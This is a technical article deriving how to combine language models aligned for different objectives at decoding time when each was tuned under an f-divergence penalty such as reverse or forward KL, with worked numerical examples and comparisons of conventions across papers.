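# Combining Aligned Language Models at Decoding Time under f-Divergence Regularizers

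## The problem and the divergences involved

Developers tune a general language model until its responses score well on some quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Users want these qualities in different proportions, and tuning a new model for every proportion takes a lot of computation. Decoding-time combination avoids this by keeping one tuned model for each quality and merging the models' predictions as they generate text, with weights that the user chooses. The correct way to merge them depends on how the developers measured the distance between the tuned model and the original model during tuning. The most common measure leads to a simple rule, while other measures from a family called f-divergences lead to different rules.

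### The task

In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write this probability as a product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. A reward R(x, y) is a numerical rating of a response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained on pairs of responses that people have compared. Direct preference optimization (DPO) tunes the policy directly on these comparisons, without a separate reward model, though its derivation still relies on an assumed reward behind the comparisons.

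Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start from one reference policy π_ref, usually a model after supervised fine-tuning on example responses. Tuning π_ref separately for each of M rewards R_1, …, R_M, with the same penalty for moving away from π_ref, gives the base policies π_1, …, π_M. A user then specifies nonnegative weights w_1, …, w_M that sum to one. The goal is to obtain the policy that tuning π_ref for the mixed reward Σ w_i R_i would have produced under that same penalty, using only the probabilities under π_ref and the π_i. No further training is allowed, and the rewards are unavailable. This is normally the case for models tuned with DPO, since there may be no reward model.

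The main attraction of combining models at decoding time is that it requires less training. Shi and colleagues observe that there are usually fewer than five objectives in practice, while the number of weightings users might want is unlimited. With three objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible weightings, so retraining for each would take 66 runs, while the combination needs only three tuned models. However, these models must all be in memory at once and share a tokenizer.

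Access to the rewards would make other methods possible. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the same weighted sum of rewards and also uses a KL penalty, but it scores partial responses with a separate value function for each objective. Each function gives the expected reward if the reference policy completes the response. Building these functions requires knowing the rewards.

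### The penalty and its strength

Tuning for a reward R maximizes

E_π[R(x, y)] − β · D(π, π_ref),

the expected reward minus a penalty on the distance D from the reference policy. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. The usual D is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. Most practical implementations still use it, according to *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026).

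Without a penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. But a learned reward model has errors, and Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Beyond Reverse KL* that the tuned model may exploit them. Shi and colleagues justify the penalty by the same problem, commonly called over-optimization, in which raising the score past some point makes the model worse.

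The penalty also preserves output diversity, but it can lower accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyzes training for planning tasks and finds that diversity keeps falling without a KL term. Adding one stops the probability of a valid step from becoming arbitrarily small but reduces accuracy on the training data. This trade-off is worthwhile when the starting model is already capable, but not when it is weak. In a mathematical reasoning test in *PrAg-PO* (2026), a β of 0.04, much larger than usual, delayed the collapse of training but left accuracy substantially lower.

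### The answer under reverse KL

The combination problem has a well-known solution for reverse KL. Liu and colleagues explain that the best policy for a single reward is proportional to π_ref · exp(R_i/β), so the log-probability of a response under π_i is its log-probability under π_ref plus R_i/β, up to a constant for the prompt. Averaging the base policies' log-probabilities with weights w_i therefore averages the rewards, and the best policy for the averaged reward is the geometric mixture, the weighted product π_1^(w_1) · … · π_M^(w_M) rescaled to sum to one. Shi and colleagues apply it one token at a time by adding the models' logits, the raw scores behind their next-token probabilities, with weights w_i. Suppose two base policies give three responses the probabilities (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.25, 0.70). With equal weights, the geometric mixture is about (0.30, 0.40, 0.30). The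 middle response is the most likely, although neither base policy ranks it first, because a product is large only where every factor is fairly large.

Because of the exponential, the optimal policy also depends strongly on β. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two responses that are equally likely under π_ref and differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward response more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. When the higher-reward response is less likely under π_ref, β determines which response the optimal policy favors. In another of their examples, the rewards are 0.75 and 1.0 and the reference log-probabilities are about −4.05 and −5.95, so the two responses should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or roughly 0.13. The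 policies they trained did switch from favoring one response to favoring the other between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The best policy for the mixed reward is therefore defined only once both β and the weights are fixed.

### f-divergences

Researchers who replace reverse KL mostly hope for more varied output. Wang and colleagues collect reports that RLHF under reverse KL narrows what a model generates, among them a finding that such models express a limited range of political views. They propose to choose the penalty from a wider class. For any convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is

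D_f(π, π_ref) = the average of f(u) over responses drawn from π_ref, where u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

The probability ratio u is 1 for a response whose probability tuning has not changed and 0.01 for one that tuning has made a hundred times less likely. The function f assigns a penalty to each ratio.

The derivative f', called the link function, gives the marginal penalty. If a policy shifts a small amount of probability ε from a response at ratio 1 to a response at ratio u, the penalty changes by about β · ε · (f'(u) − f'(1)). The formulas below follow Wang and colleagues, except for the Jeffreys divergence, which Shi and colleagues add. The last two columns give f'(u) − f'(1) at two extreme ratios, with f'(1) set to zero for total variation because its f has a kink at 1.

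| Divergence | f(u) | f'(u) | Marginal price at u = 0.01 | Marginal price at u = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | −4.6 | 4.6 |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | −99 | 0.99 |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | −3.9 | 0.68 |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α) / (α(α−1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α | −18 (α = 0.5) | 1.8 (α = 0.5) |
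| Jeffreys | u log u − log u | log u − 1/u + 1 | −104 | 5.6 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) | −2.0 | 198 |
| Total variation | ½ · abs(u − 1) | −½ below 1, +½ above 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A negative marginal penalty means that restoring probability to a response reduces the total penalty, so a large negative value strongly discourages making a rare response rarer. Forward KL strongly penalizes further decreases when u is near zero but barely penalizes further increases when u is large. Chi-squared penalizes a response only slightly for becoming very rare, but heavily for becoming a hundred times more likely. Reverse KL lies between them, and its marginal penalty changes by the same amount each time u doubles. Jeffreys is the sum of the two KL divergences and penalizes both extremes. Total variation applies the same penalty to every unit of probability moved, wherever it goes.

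The total penalty for losing a response is separate from the marginal penalty. Suppose a response has probability 0.1 under π_ref, and a policy reduces that probability while keeping all other responses in proportion. As the probability approaches zero, reverse KL rises to only about 0.105, whereas forward KL grows without limit, reaching about 0.6 at probability 0.0001 and about 1.5 at 10^(−8). Reverse KL therefore only lightly penalizes a policy that has almost eliminated a tenth of the reference policy's probability mass. Its slope at zero is still infinite, so removing the last of the probability is never optimal. The first five divergences in the table share this property, which makes their f barrier functions, while under chi-squared and total variation a response's probability can fall to zero.

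At large u, the marginal penalty approaches a ceiling of 1 under forward KL, about 0.69 under Jensen-Shannon and 1/α under the α-divergences. Once a response is well above its reference probability, the penalty per unit of added probability barely rises. Forward KL keeps rare responses from disappearing but does little to stop one response from taking most of the probability.

Close to u = 1 these contrasts disappear, because every smooth f in the table is roughly a multiple of (u − 1)², and the two KL divergences share the same multiple. The two differ noticeably only once the policy has moved away from the reference. *ARMOR* (2026) gives an example from training runs with a reverse-KL penalty, where raising β shrank the reverse KL drastically while the forward KL between the same two models fell much more slowly. The paper attributes the gap to reasoning paths that the tuned model had dropped.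 A penalty strong enough to close the gap also suppressed useful exploration.

Reverse KL is usually called "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering". Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) explain these labels in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. Reverse KL penalizes a policy for putting probability where the target distribution has little, but it tolerates missing whole regions of the target. Forward KL penalizes missing those regions, which often leaves some probability on poor responses. GX-Chen and colleagues object to applying these labels to KL penalties in reinforcement learning. The labels describe what happens when a restricted distribution, such as a single bell curve, approximates a complicated target; a flexible model can match the target under either divergence. In reward maximization, the penalty helps determine the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that both KL penalties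 can have optimal policies with one peak or several, depending mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. If two responses have equal rewards, neither penalty raises the less likely one relative to the other.

The objection seems mathematically correct, but the two directions could still differ in practice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares them on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, and gets better results in mathematics with reverse KL, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more random than the task required. This result fits the shorthand, but it covers only one model and one kind of task.

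### Conventions that differ between papers

Here, forward KL means KL(π_ref‖π), a penalty measured against the reference policy. Kruszewski and colleagues use the term for a divergence measured from a target distribution, which they obtain by removing incorrect answers from the untuned model's output. Results for one use do not always hold for the other. Tuning with a reverse-KL penalty is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL to a fixed target, the optimal policy. By contrast, GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient for tuning with a forward-KL penalty is not, in general, that of a forward KL to any fixed target.

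Training code can also obscure which direction of KL a policy was trained with. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) analyzes K3, a popular way of estimating reverse KL from samples. Its average value is correct, but differentiating it directly gives the gradient of forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues mention that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, may have ended up with forward KL this way. A base policy documented as using reverse KL could therefore need a different combination rule from the one used for reverse KL.

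Papers also define α differently. In the table, as in Wang and colleagues, α = 0 is reverse KL and α = 1 is forward KL. Kruszewski and colleagues put forward KL at 0 and reverse KL at 1, so their α is one minus the α of the table. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) also recovers the usual KL penalty as α approaches 1. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a third scale, from −1 for forward KL to +1 for reverse KL. The "0.3-divergence" in the experiments of Shi and colleagues would be 0.7 on the second scale and 0.4 on the third.

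Shi and colleagues' table of divergences also has a sign error. It gives the denominator of f for the α-divergence as α(1−α), whereas Wang and colleagues give α(α−1). For α between 0 and 1, the misprint would make f concave and its derivative the negative of the f' printed beside it. The error does not affect their formulas for combining policies, because those use only f', which is printed correctly.

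Some differences in how papers define f are harmless. For example, *EMA Policy Gradient* writes reverse KL with f(u) = u log u − u + 1 instead of u log u. Adding a multiple of u − 1 to f shifts f' by a constant and leaves the divergence unchanged, because u averages to one under π_ref. Multiplying f by a constant, however, scales the divergence. The same paper puts ½ before the Jensen-Shannon f, so a given β is half as strong there as in papers that omit the ½.

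## The best policy for a single reward

In theory, each base policy is the exact solution to the problem of maximizing one reward minus one penalty. Any rule for combining base policies depends on the form of that solution. Under reverse KL, the solution is proportional to π_ref · exp(R/β), and a short calculation gives the counterpart for other f-divergences. The calculation treats one prompt at a time, so r(y) stands for R(x, y) below. "The optimum" means the best of all probability distributions over responses, whether or not a network can represent it.

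### Deriving the optimum

The calculation is simplest in terms of the probability ratio u(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y). Writing E_ref for an average over responses drawn from π_ref, the objective becomes

E_ref[u · r − β f(u)],

and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one becomes E_ref[u] = 1. A Lagrange multiplier λ moves this requirement into the objective:

L = E_ref[u · r − β f(u)] − λ (E_ref[u] − 1).

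Each response now contributes its own separate term. Setting the derivative with respect to u(y) to zero gives r(y) − β f'(u(y)) − λ = 0, and solving for u gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · (f')⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β).

The constant λ makes these probabilities sum to one. At the optimum, the reward minus the marginal penalty, r(y) − β f'(u(y)), equals λ for every response. If two responses differed in this quantity, moving a little probability to the one with the higher value would improve the policy. Because f is convex, every local maximum of the objective is a global maximum, and if f is strictly convex, there is only one.

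Probabilities must also be nonnegative. Wang and colleagues enforce this with a second multiplier for each response, and prove that this multiplier is zero when π_ref gives every response some probability and f' is invertible and undefined at zero. The barrier functions in the earlier table meet the conditions on f'. Under chi-squared, the formula can produce a negative number, and the best probability is then zero.

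### Reducing the problem to one number

For a fixed λ, the best u for a response maximizes u(r − λ) − β f(u). The maximum equals β f*((r − λ)/β), where

f*(v) = the maximum over u ≥ 0 of uv − f(u)

is the Legendre transform of f. Its derivative is the maximizing u, which is (f')⁻¹(v). The reason is that a small change in v changes uv − f(u) by u times that change, while the resulting adjustment of u has no first-order effect at a maximum. Substituting f* into L leaves a function of λ alone:

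G(λ) = λ + β E_ref[f*((r − λ)/β)].

Every valid policy satisfies E_ref[u] = 1, so its L equals its original objective, and G(λ) is at least as large. Minimizing G therefore gives the best policy. The slope of G is 1 − E_ref[(f')⁻¹((r − λ)/β)], which is zero exactly when the probabilities sum to one. A search for the single number λ thus replaces a problem with one unknown for every possible response. The search is easy if the sum over responses is available, because the total probability falls as λ rises.

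The table gives both functions for the definitions of f used earlier.

| Divergence | (f')⁻¹(v) | f*(v) | Range of v | Range of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | exp(v − 1) | exp(v − 1) | any | any |
| Forward KL | −1/v | −1 − log(−v) | v < 0 | λ > max r |
| Jensen-Shannon | exp(v) / (2 − exp(v)) | −log(2 − exp(v)) | v < log 2 | λ > max r − β log 2 |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (1 − αv)^(−1/α) | ((1 − αv)^(−(1−α)/α) − 1) / (1 − α) | v < 1/α | λ > max r − β/α |

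For reverse KL, minimizing G gives λ = β log E_ref[exp(r/β)] − β, and the best value of the objective is β log E_ref[exp(r/β)]. The other rows have no general formula for λ.

The forward-KL row gives π*(y) = β π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where the condition λ > max r keeps every denominator positive. *EMA Policy Gradient* derives the same expression and credits *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) with a similar result. The 2020 paper studies AlphaZero, a game-playing program that chooses moves by searching ahead from the current position. It shows that the share of search visits each move receives approximates the solution of a regularized policy optimization problem.

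In its table of solutions, *EMA Policy Gradient* adds u − 1 to the forward-KL f. This lowers λ by β and changes its bound to λ > max r − β, but the policy stays the same. A value of λ from one paper is therefore meaningful only with that paper's f.

### Why the normalizer usually stays inside

Under reverse KL, exp((r − λ)/β − 1) is the product of exp(r/β) and exp(−λ/β − 1). The second factor is the same for every response, so multiplying by it amounts to dividing by a normalizing constant.

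We can move λ outside (f')⁻¹ only for reverse KL. Doing so requires (f')⁻¹(s − t) to equal (f')⁻¹(s) times a function of t alone, for all s and t. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, so the link function f' must be a logarithm times a constant, plus another constant, which gives reverse KL at some strength.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless begin their derivation of f-DPO, a method that trains directly on preference comparisons, by writing

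π*(y) = (1/Z) · π_ref(y) · (f')⁻¹(r(y)/β)

for every f. They then replace it with the multiplier version. The reason they give is practical: when Z sits inside f', it does not cancel between two responses to the same prompt, and estimating it takes many samples. But the problem is more serious than inconvenience, because the formula with Z outside generally describes a different policy.

A small example shows the error. Suppose π_ref = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), r = (0, 0, 1) and β = 2, with forward KL written as f(u) = −log u + u − 1, so that (f')⁻¹(v) = 1/(1 − v). The formula that divides by Z at the end gives the third response a probability of 0.333. Subtracting 1 from all three rewards changes that to 0.273, even though the subtraction lowers every policy's expected reward by the same amount and so cannot change which policy is best. The multiplier version gives 0.306 in both cases, because λ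 changes to offset the subtraction. With f(u) = −log u, the formula that divides by Z fails outright, since a reward of zero leads to division by zero. The training loss of f-DPO uses the multiplier version, so it does not have this error.

### A worked example

The same three responses show how β and the divergence shape the optimum. Only the third response earns a reward, as if it were the one correct answer. Under forward KL, the probabilities sum to one when

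0.8β/λ + 0.2β/(λ − 1) = 1.

At β = 1 this becomes λ² − 2λ + 0.8 = 0, with solutions of about 1.447 and 0.553. The larger solution gives the third response a probability of 0.2/0.447 = 0.447. The condition λ > max r rules out the smaller solution, which also makes the numbers sum to one but assigns the third response −0.447. Under reverse KL, the third response has a probability of 0.2e/(0.8 + 0.2e) = 0.405.

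*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) solves this problem for any reward that is 1 for correct responses and 0 for the rest. If the reference policy is correct with probability q, the forward-KL optimum is correct with probability

(1 − β + √((β − 1)² + 4βq)) / 2.

The reverse-KL optimum adds 1/β to the log-odds of q. Setting q = 0.2 reproduces the numbers above. The next table also covers the other divergences, using the same optimality condition.

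| Divergence | Third response, β = 1 | Other two together, β = 0.1 | Other two together, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.405 | 0.018% | below 10^(−40)% |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 0.429 | 2.7% | 0.031% |
| Forward KL | 0.447 | 7.8% | 0.80% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.682 | 0.003% | below 10^(−40)% |
| Chi-squared | 0.280 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows are directly comparable because their f functions have the same curvature at u = 1, so a given β penalizes small changes equally. The curvature is half as large for Jensen-Shannon and twice as large for chi-squared. Doubling β to 2 for Jensen-Shannon corrects for the smaller curvature and gives the third response 0.433, close to the two KL results.

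Forward KL moves more probability to the rewarded response than reverse KL does at β = 1, but less at β = 0.1. The two move the same amount near β = 0.49, so neither is the stricter penalty at every β.

### Exponential and hyperbolic suppression

The last column of the table shows how quickly the probability of worse responses declines as β falls. Let d be the difference between the highest reward and the reward of some other response. Under reverse KL, the probability ratio of that response is exp(−d/β) times the ratio of the best one. Under forward KL, its ratio is β/(λ − r), which is close to β/d for small β because λ approaches max r. This decline is hyperbolic, so cutting β tenfold cuts the probability of the worse responses about tenfold, from 7.8% to 0.80% in the example. The α-divergences fall in between, with a ratio of about (β/(αd))^(1/α). At α = 0.5, cutting β tenfold cuts the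 probability about a hundredfold. Jensen-Shannon behaves like reverse KL because its link function is close to log(2u) for small u, which makes the inverse nearly exponential.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the reverse-KL optimum gives every possible action some probability, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse onto a few of them. The proof is correct, but the conclusion holds only formally, because some of those probabilities can be tiny. At a probability of 0.018%, the other two responses appear about once in 5,500 samples, and at β = 0.01 they would never appear in practice.

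Under forward KL, the ceiling on the marginal penalty creates a different problem by letting a very rare response become dominant. Suppose one response has the highest reward, and d is now its lead over the second-best. Every other response has λ − r greater than d and hence a ratio below β/d. Together they receive less than β/d of the probability, so the best response receives more than 1 − β/d, however unlikely it was under π_ref. With a reward of 1 for a response that the reference policy produces once in a billion samples, and 0 for everything else, forward KL at β = 0.1 gives that response 90%. Reverse KL gives it about 0.002%, because no ratio can exceed exp(1/β), or about 22,000.

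This difference matters when r comes from a learned reward model, because a rare response with a very high score may well be one that the model has scored wrongly. Reinforcement learning would seldom sample such a response, so a trained policy might never reach this optimum, but the forward-KL penalty itself would do little to stop the policy from favoring the response.

### Does the forward-KL optimum cover more modes?

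Forward KL is usually described as "mass covering", which suggests that its optimum spreads probability over more good responses. GX-Chen and colleagues had already disputed this on general grounds, and the formulas from 2026 allow a more exact test.

The claim fails when the reward is either 0 or 1. Under both KL penalties, the closed-form solution above changes only how probability is divided between correct and incorrect responses. Within each group, responses keep their proportions from the reference policy. The two penalties produce the same set of policies, but at different values of β. In the worked example, the forward-KL optimum at β = 0.1 is identical to the reverse-KL optimum at β ≈ 0.26.

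The same reasoning applies to any strictly convex f, because u depends on a response only through its reward. Forward KL at a small β therefore preserves the incorrect responses. The paper treats this as a drawback of any penalty on the whole policy, and proposes penalizing only changes in the relative probabilities of correct responses. The optimal policy under this penalty is always correct and keeps the reference policy's variety among correct answers.

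With three or more reward levels, the two optima do differ, though not in the way the label suggests. *EMA Policy Gradient* shows that the forward-KL optimum for a reward r equals the reverse-KL optimum for a transformed reward, −β log(λ − r) plus a constant. The transformation is strictly convex, so it stretches differences between high rewards relative to differences between low ones. Take three responses that are equally likely under π_ref, with rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1:

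| Penalty | Reward 0 | Reward 0.9 | Reward 1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, β = 0.1 | 3.2% | 23% | 74% | 0.945 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 0.003% | 27% | 73% | 0.973 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.271 | 1.5% | 40% | 58% | 0.945 |

The first and last rows have the same expected reward. Forward KL puts more probability than reverse KL on both the worst and the best response, and much less on the response that is nearly as good as the best. Someone who wants varied, high-quality answers would prefer the reverse-KL policy here. Forward KL is "covering" only in the sense that it penalizes pushing any response's probability close to zero.

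Neither penalty prevents concentration when β is small compared with the differences in reward. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) studies groups of responses, called strategies, that training updates tend to strengthen or weaken together. It proves that, under a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty, the optimal distribution gives nearly all the probability to the best strategy if that strategy's lead in reward, divided by β, exceeds some finite threshold. The theorem establishes that a threshold exists, but its size depends heavily on the divergence. In the worked example, reducing the other two responses to 1% requires a lead of about 6β under reverse KL and about 80β under forward KL. The choice of divergence therefore makes a practical difference to how sensitive the optimum is to β, but the optimum still concentrates when β is small enough.

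If the optimum preserves the variety of correct answers, the loss of variety in trained models needs another explanation. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proposes one for reverse KL. He proves that, with a reward of 0 or 1, the optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to correct responses as β falls to zero. He argues that trained models miss this target because the network cannot represent it exactly.

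For a small β, the objective then gives accuracy more weight than closeness to the target. His example compares two policies on five possible responses, three of them correct. One policy is 93% accurate and close to the target, while the other is 98% accurate but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. By his numbers, the narrow policy scores better on the objective when β is below about 0.064. The argument depends on which policies the network can represent, and an example with five responses can't establish that for a language model.

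*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward itself causes the collapse, and that the KL penalty only works against it. It proposes dividing each reward by the policy's probability of reaching that outcome. Without a KL penalty, the resulting policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. Adding the penalty moves the policy toward the reference policy. The two explanations are compatible, since Dymetman also finds that expected reward alone doesn't favor a varied set of correct answers over a single one. Both explanations suggest that the choice between forward and reverse KL matters less than β, the reward and the network's limits.

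### Infinitely many responses

The derivation assumed a finite list of responses. Without a limit on length, a language model can produce infinitely many, and the optimum may not exist.

Under reverse KL, an unbounded reward can make the normalizing sum infinite. Dymetman prevents this by assuming that the reward has an upper bound. For example, suppose that the responses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, that π_ref gives response n a probability of 2^(−n), and that response n has a reward of n. The sum of 2^(−n) · exp(n/β) is then infinite for any β up to 1/log 2, or about 1.44, and the objective has no upper bound.

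Forward KL can fail even when the reward is bounded. If π_ref is the same and response n has a reward of 1 − 1/n, which approaches 1 but never reaches it, the multiplier λ must be at least 1. At λ = 1, the formula gives response n a probability of β · n · 2^(−n), and these probabilities add up to only 2β. A larger λ makes the total smaller, so for any β below 0.5, no value of λ makes the probabilities sum to one. At β = 0.25 and λ = 1, half the probability is missing. A policy could put that half on response 100, but it would do slightly better with response 101, and better still with response 102, so no policy is best. The other divergences whose marginal penalty has a ceiling, Jensen-Shannon and the α-divergences, can fail in the same way.

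A maximum length makes the list finite again and guarantees an optimum, but that optimum may favor responses that the reference policy almost never produces. If the list here stops at response 30, the forward-KL optimum at β = 0.25 gives that last response about 44% of the probability, although the reference policy produces it about once in a billion samples. The reverse-KL optimum gives it a probability of about six in a billion.

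## The exact rule for combining several policies

The formula for the best policy turns a reward into a policy. Inverting it recovers the reward, up to a constant, from a tuned policy, the reference policy and f. To combine policies whose rewards are unavailable, one can therefore recover each reward, average the rewards with the user's weights, and compute the best policy for the average.

### From policies to rewards and back

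Each base policy satisfies the optimality condition for its own reward R_i, with its own multiplier λ_i. Writing u_i for π_i/π_ref and rearranging gives

R_i(y) = β f'(u_i(y)) + λ_i.

The term β f'(u_i) is the implied reward of the base policy π_i. Wang and colleagues prove this relation for barrier functions. The constant λ_i depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it has no effect on which policy is best. Averaging over the base policies gives

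Σ w_i R_i(y) = β Σ w_i f'(u_i(y)) + Σ w_i λ_i.

The last step is to put this average into the formula for a single reward. If λ* is the multiplier for the mixed reward, the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · (f')⁻¹(Σ w_i f'(u_i(y)) − Z), where Z = (λ* − Σ w_i λ_i)/β.

Shi and colleagues prove this rule and call their method multi-objective decoding (MOD). Their proof of the single-reward formula defines the normalizer Z as β times the multiplier, when it should be the multiplier divided by β. The error is harmless because Z is just the number that makes the probabilities sum to one, and nobody computes it from the multipliers.

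The rule doesn't contain the strength β, so a user who has the policies doesn't need to know β. Differences in how papers define f also matter less here than they did for λ. Multiplying f by a constant multiplies Z by the same constant and leaves π* unchanged. Adding a multiple of u − 1 to f changes neither Z nor π*, as long as the weights sum to one.

The rule assumes that every base policy was tuned with the same β. If π_i was tuned at strength β_i and the target strength is β, its implied reward is β_i f'(u_i), and its weight in the rule becomes w_i β_i/β. Suppose two policies were tuned under reverse KL at strengths of 0.2 and 0.1, and the target is an equal mix at 0.1. The weights become 1 and 0.5, and the best policy is proportional to π_1 · π_2^0.5 · π_ref^(−0.5). With only one base policy, the same adjustment changes the strength of the penalty after training. Shi and colleagues show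 that an existing decoding method, DeRa, does this for reverse KL.

The weights apply to rewards in whatever units the tuning used, so they are hard to interpret. If one policy's implied rewards are twice as spread out as another's, equal weights give it about twice the influence. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, object that users seldom state explicit weights, and ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean. They maximize one objective and require a minimum level of the others. Their solution is still the best policy for a weighted sum, but the required levels determine the weights. The objection therefore concerns how to choose the weights and leaves the combination rule unchanged.

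### The rule for each divergence

Substituting each link function and its inverse gives these formulas, which match those of Shi and colleagues after rearrangement. Z has a different value in each row.

| Divergence | Best policy π*(y) for the mixed reward |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL | exp(−Z) · π_1^(w_1) · … · π_M^(w_M) |
| Forward KL | 1 / (Σ w_i/π_i + Z/π_ref) |
| Jensen-Shannon | π_ref / (exp(Z) · (1 + π_ref/π_1)^(w_1) · … · (1 + π_ref/π_M)^(w_M) − 1) |
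| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (Σ w_i π_i^(−α) + αZ π_ref^(−α))^(−1/α) |

The Jeffreys divergence has no such formula in elementary functions, because its link function contains both log u and 1/u. The link function's inverse is 1/W(exp(1 − v)), where W is the Lambert function, which standard numerical software can evaluate.

Log-probabilities add under reverse KL because its link function is a logarithm. The average of log(π_i/π_ref) is the average of log π_i minus log π_ref, and the factor π_ref in front of the rule cancels the log π_ref term. As with a single reward, Z only rescales the result.

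Under forward KL, reciprocals add instead:

1/π* = Σ w_i/π_i + Z/π_ref.

The reference policy enters this sum like another base policy with weight Z, which is negative unless all the base policies with positive weight agree. This is because f' is concave for every divergence in the table, so applying f' to the ratios, averaging the results and applying the inverse of f' gives at most the ratios' ordinary average. These ordinary averages, weighted by π_ref, sum to one. If Z were zero, the probabilities would therefore sum to at most one, so Z has to be negative to make up any shortfall.

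Because of this term, the result depends on the reference policy as well as the base policies. Suppose two responses have the same probability under every base policy, but the reference policy produces one of them less often. Tuning has raised the rarer response by a larger factor, so its implied reward is higher. Under reverse KL, its lower starting probability exactly offsets the higher reward, and both responses end up equally likely. Under forward KL and the α-divergences, the response rarer under π_ref ends up more likely whenever the base policies disagree on some response.

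### A worked example

In an example with three responses, the reference policy is π_ref = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and two equally weighted base policies are π_1 = (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and π_2 = (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). The first policy strongly favors the first response over the second, the second policy does the reverse, and both leave the third response's probability unchanged. Their probability ratios to π_ref are (1.75, 0.25, 1) and (0.25, 1.75, 1).

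Under forward KL, the link function −1/u turns the first response's ratios into −0.571 and −4, which average −2.286. The second response has the same average by symmetry, and the third has an average of −1. The probabilities sum to one when

0.8/(Z + 2.286) + 0.2/(Z + 1) = 1,

which simplifies to Z² + 2.286Z + 1.029 = 0. The solutions are about −0.616 and −1.670, but the second would give the third response a negative probability. With Z = −0.616, the third response gets 0.2/0.384 = 0.521, and each of the others gets 0.4/1.670 = 0.240.

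The next table repeats the calculation for the other divergences. The last two columns give differences in implied reward, in units of β.

| Divergence | Z | First and second, each | Third | First over second, according to π_1 | Third over first, after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | −0.316 | 0.363 | 0.274 | 1.95 | 0.41 |
| Jensen-Shannon | −0.234 | 0.328 | 0.343 | 1.16 | 0.34 |
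| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | −0.515 | 0.319 | 0.363 | 2.49 | 0.76 |
| Forward KL | −0.616 | 0.240 | 0.521 | 3.43 | 1.29 |

With the Jeffreys divergence, the combined policy gives the third response a probability of 0.385. Averaging the policies' probabilities gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which is the same as the reference policy, so in this case averaging undoes all the tuning.

All the rules favor the response that neither policy has made less likely, but by very different amounts. The same two policies imply different rewards under each divergence (last two columns), so each row solves a different problem. The comparison therefore doesn't show that forward KL is better at finding compromises. Cutting a response to a quarter of its reference probability takes a larger difference in reward under a forward-KL penalty than under a reverse-KL penalty. Each row is correct only if the base policies were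 trained with that row's penalty.

The two rules also differ when the weights are unequal. If π_1 has a weight of 0.7, the geometric mixture is about (0.507, 0.233, 0.260), and the first response is the most likely. The forward-KL rule gives about (0.383, 0.166, 0.451), so the third response is still the most likely, even though π_1 favors the first and has most of the weight.

### Finding the normalizer

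With two distinct averages, as in the example, Z is the solution of a quadratic equation under forward KL. With more distinct averages, Z must be found numerically. A search like the one for λ works because the total probability again falls as Z rises. Shi and colleagues use bisection, which starts with an interval that contains Z, tests its midpoint, and keeps the half where Z must lie.

Let s(y) = Σ w_i f'(u_i(y)) be the averaged link value of a response y. The paper's starting interval for Z runs from min s − f'(1) to max s − f'(1), with the minimum and maximum taken over all responses. At the upper end, every s(y) − Z is at most f'(1), so every ratio is at most 1, and so is the total. At the lower end, every ratio should be at least 1, which makes the total at least 1.

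The argument about the lower end assumes that f' has no upper bound. Under forward KL, f' is always negative, so its inverse is defined only for negative inputs. In the example, the interval runs from −1.286 to 0. At −1.286, the input for the third response is +0.286, and the formula returns a probability of −0.7. The probabilities then sum to 0.1 instead of at least 1. A root-finding routine that checks for opposite signs at the two ends would stop with an error.

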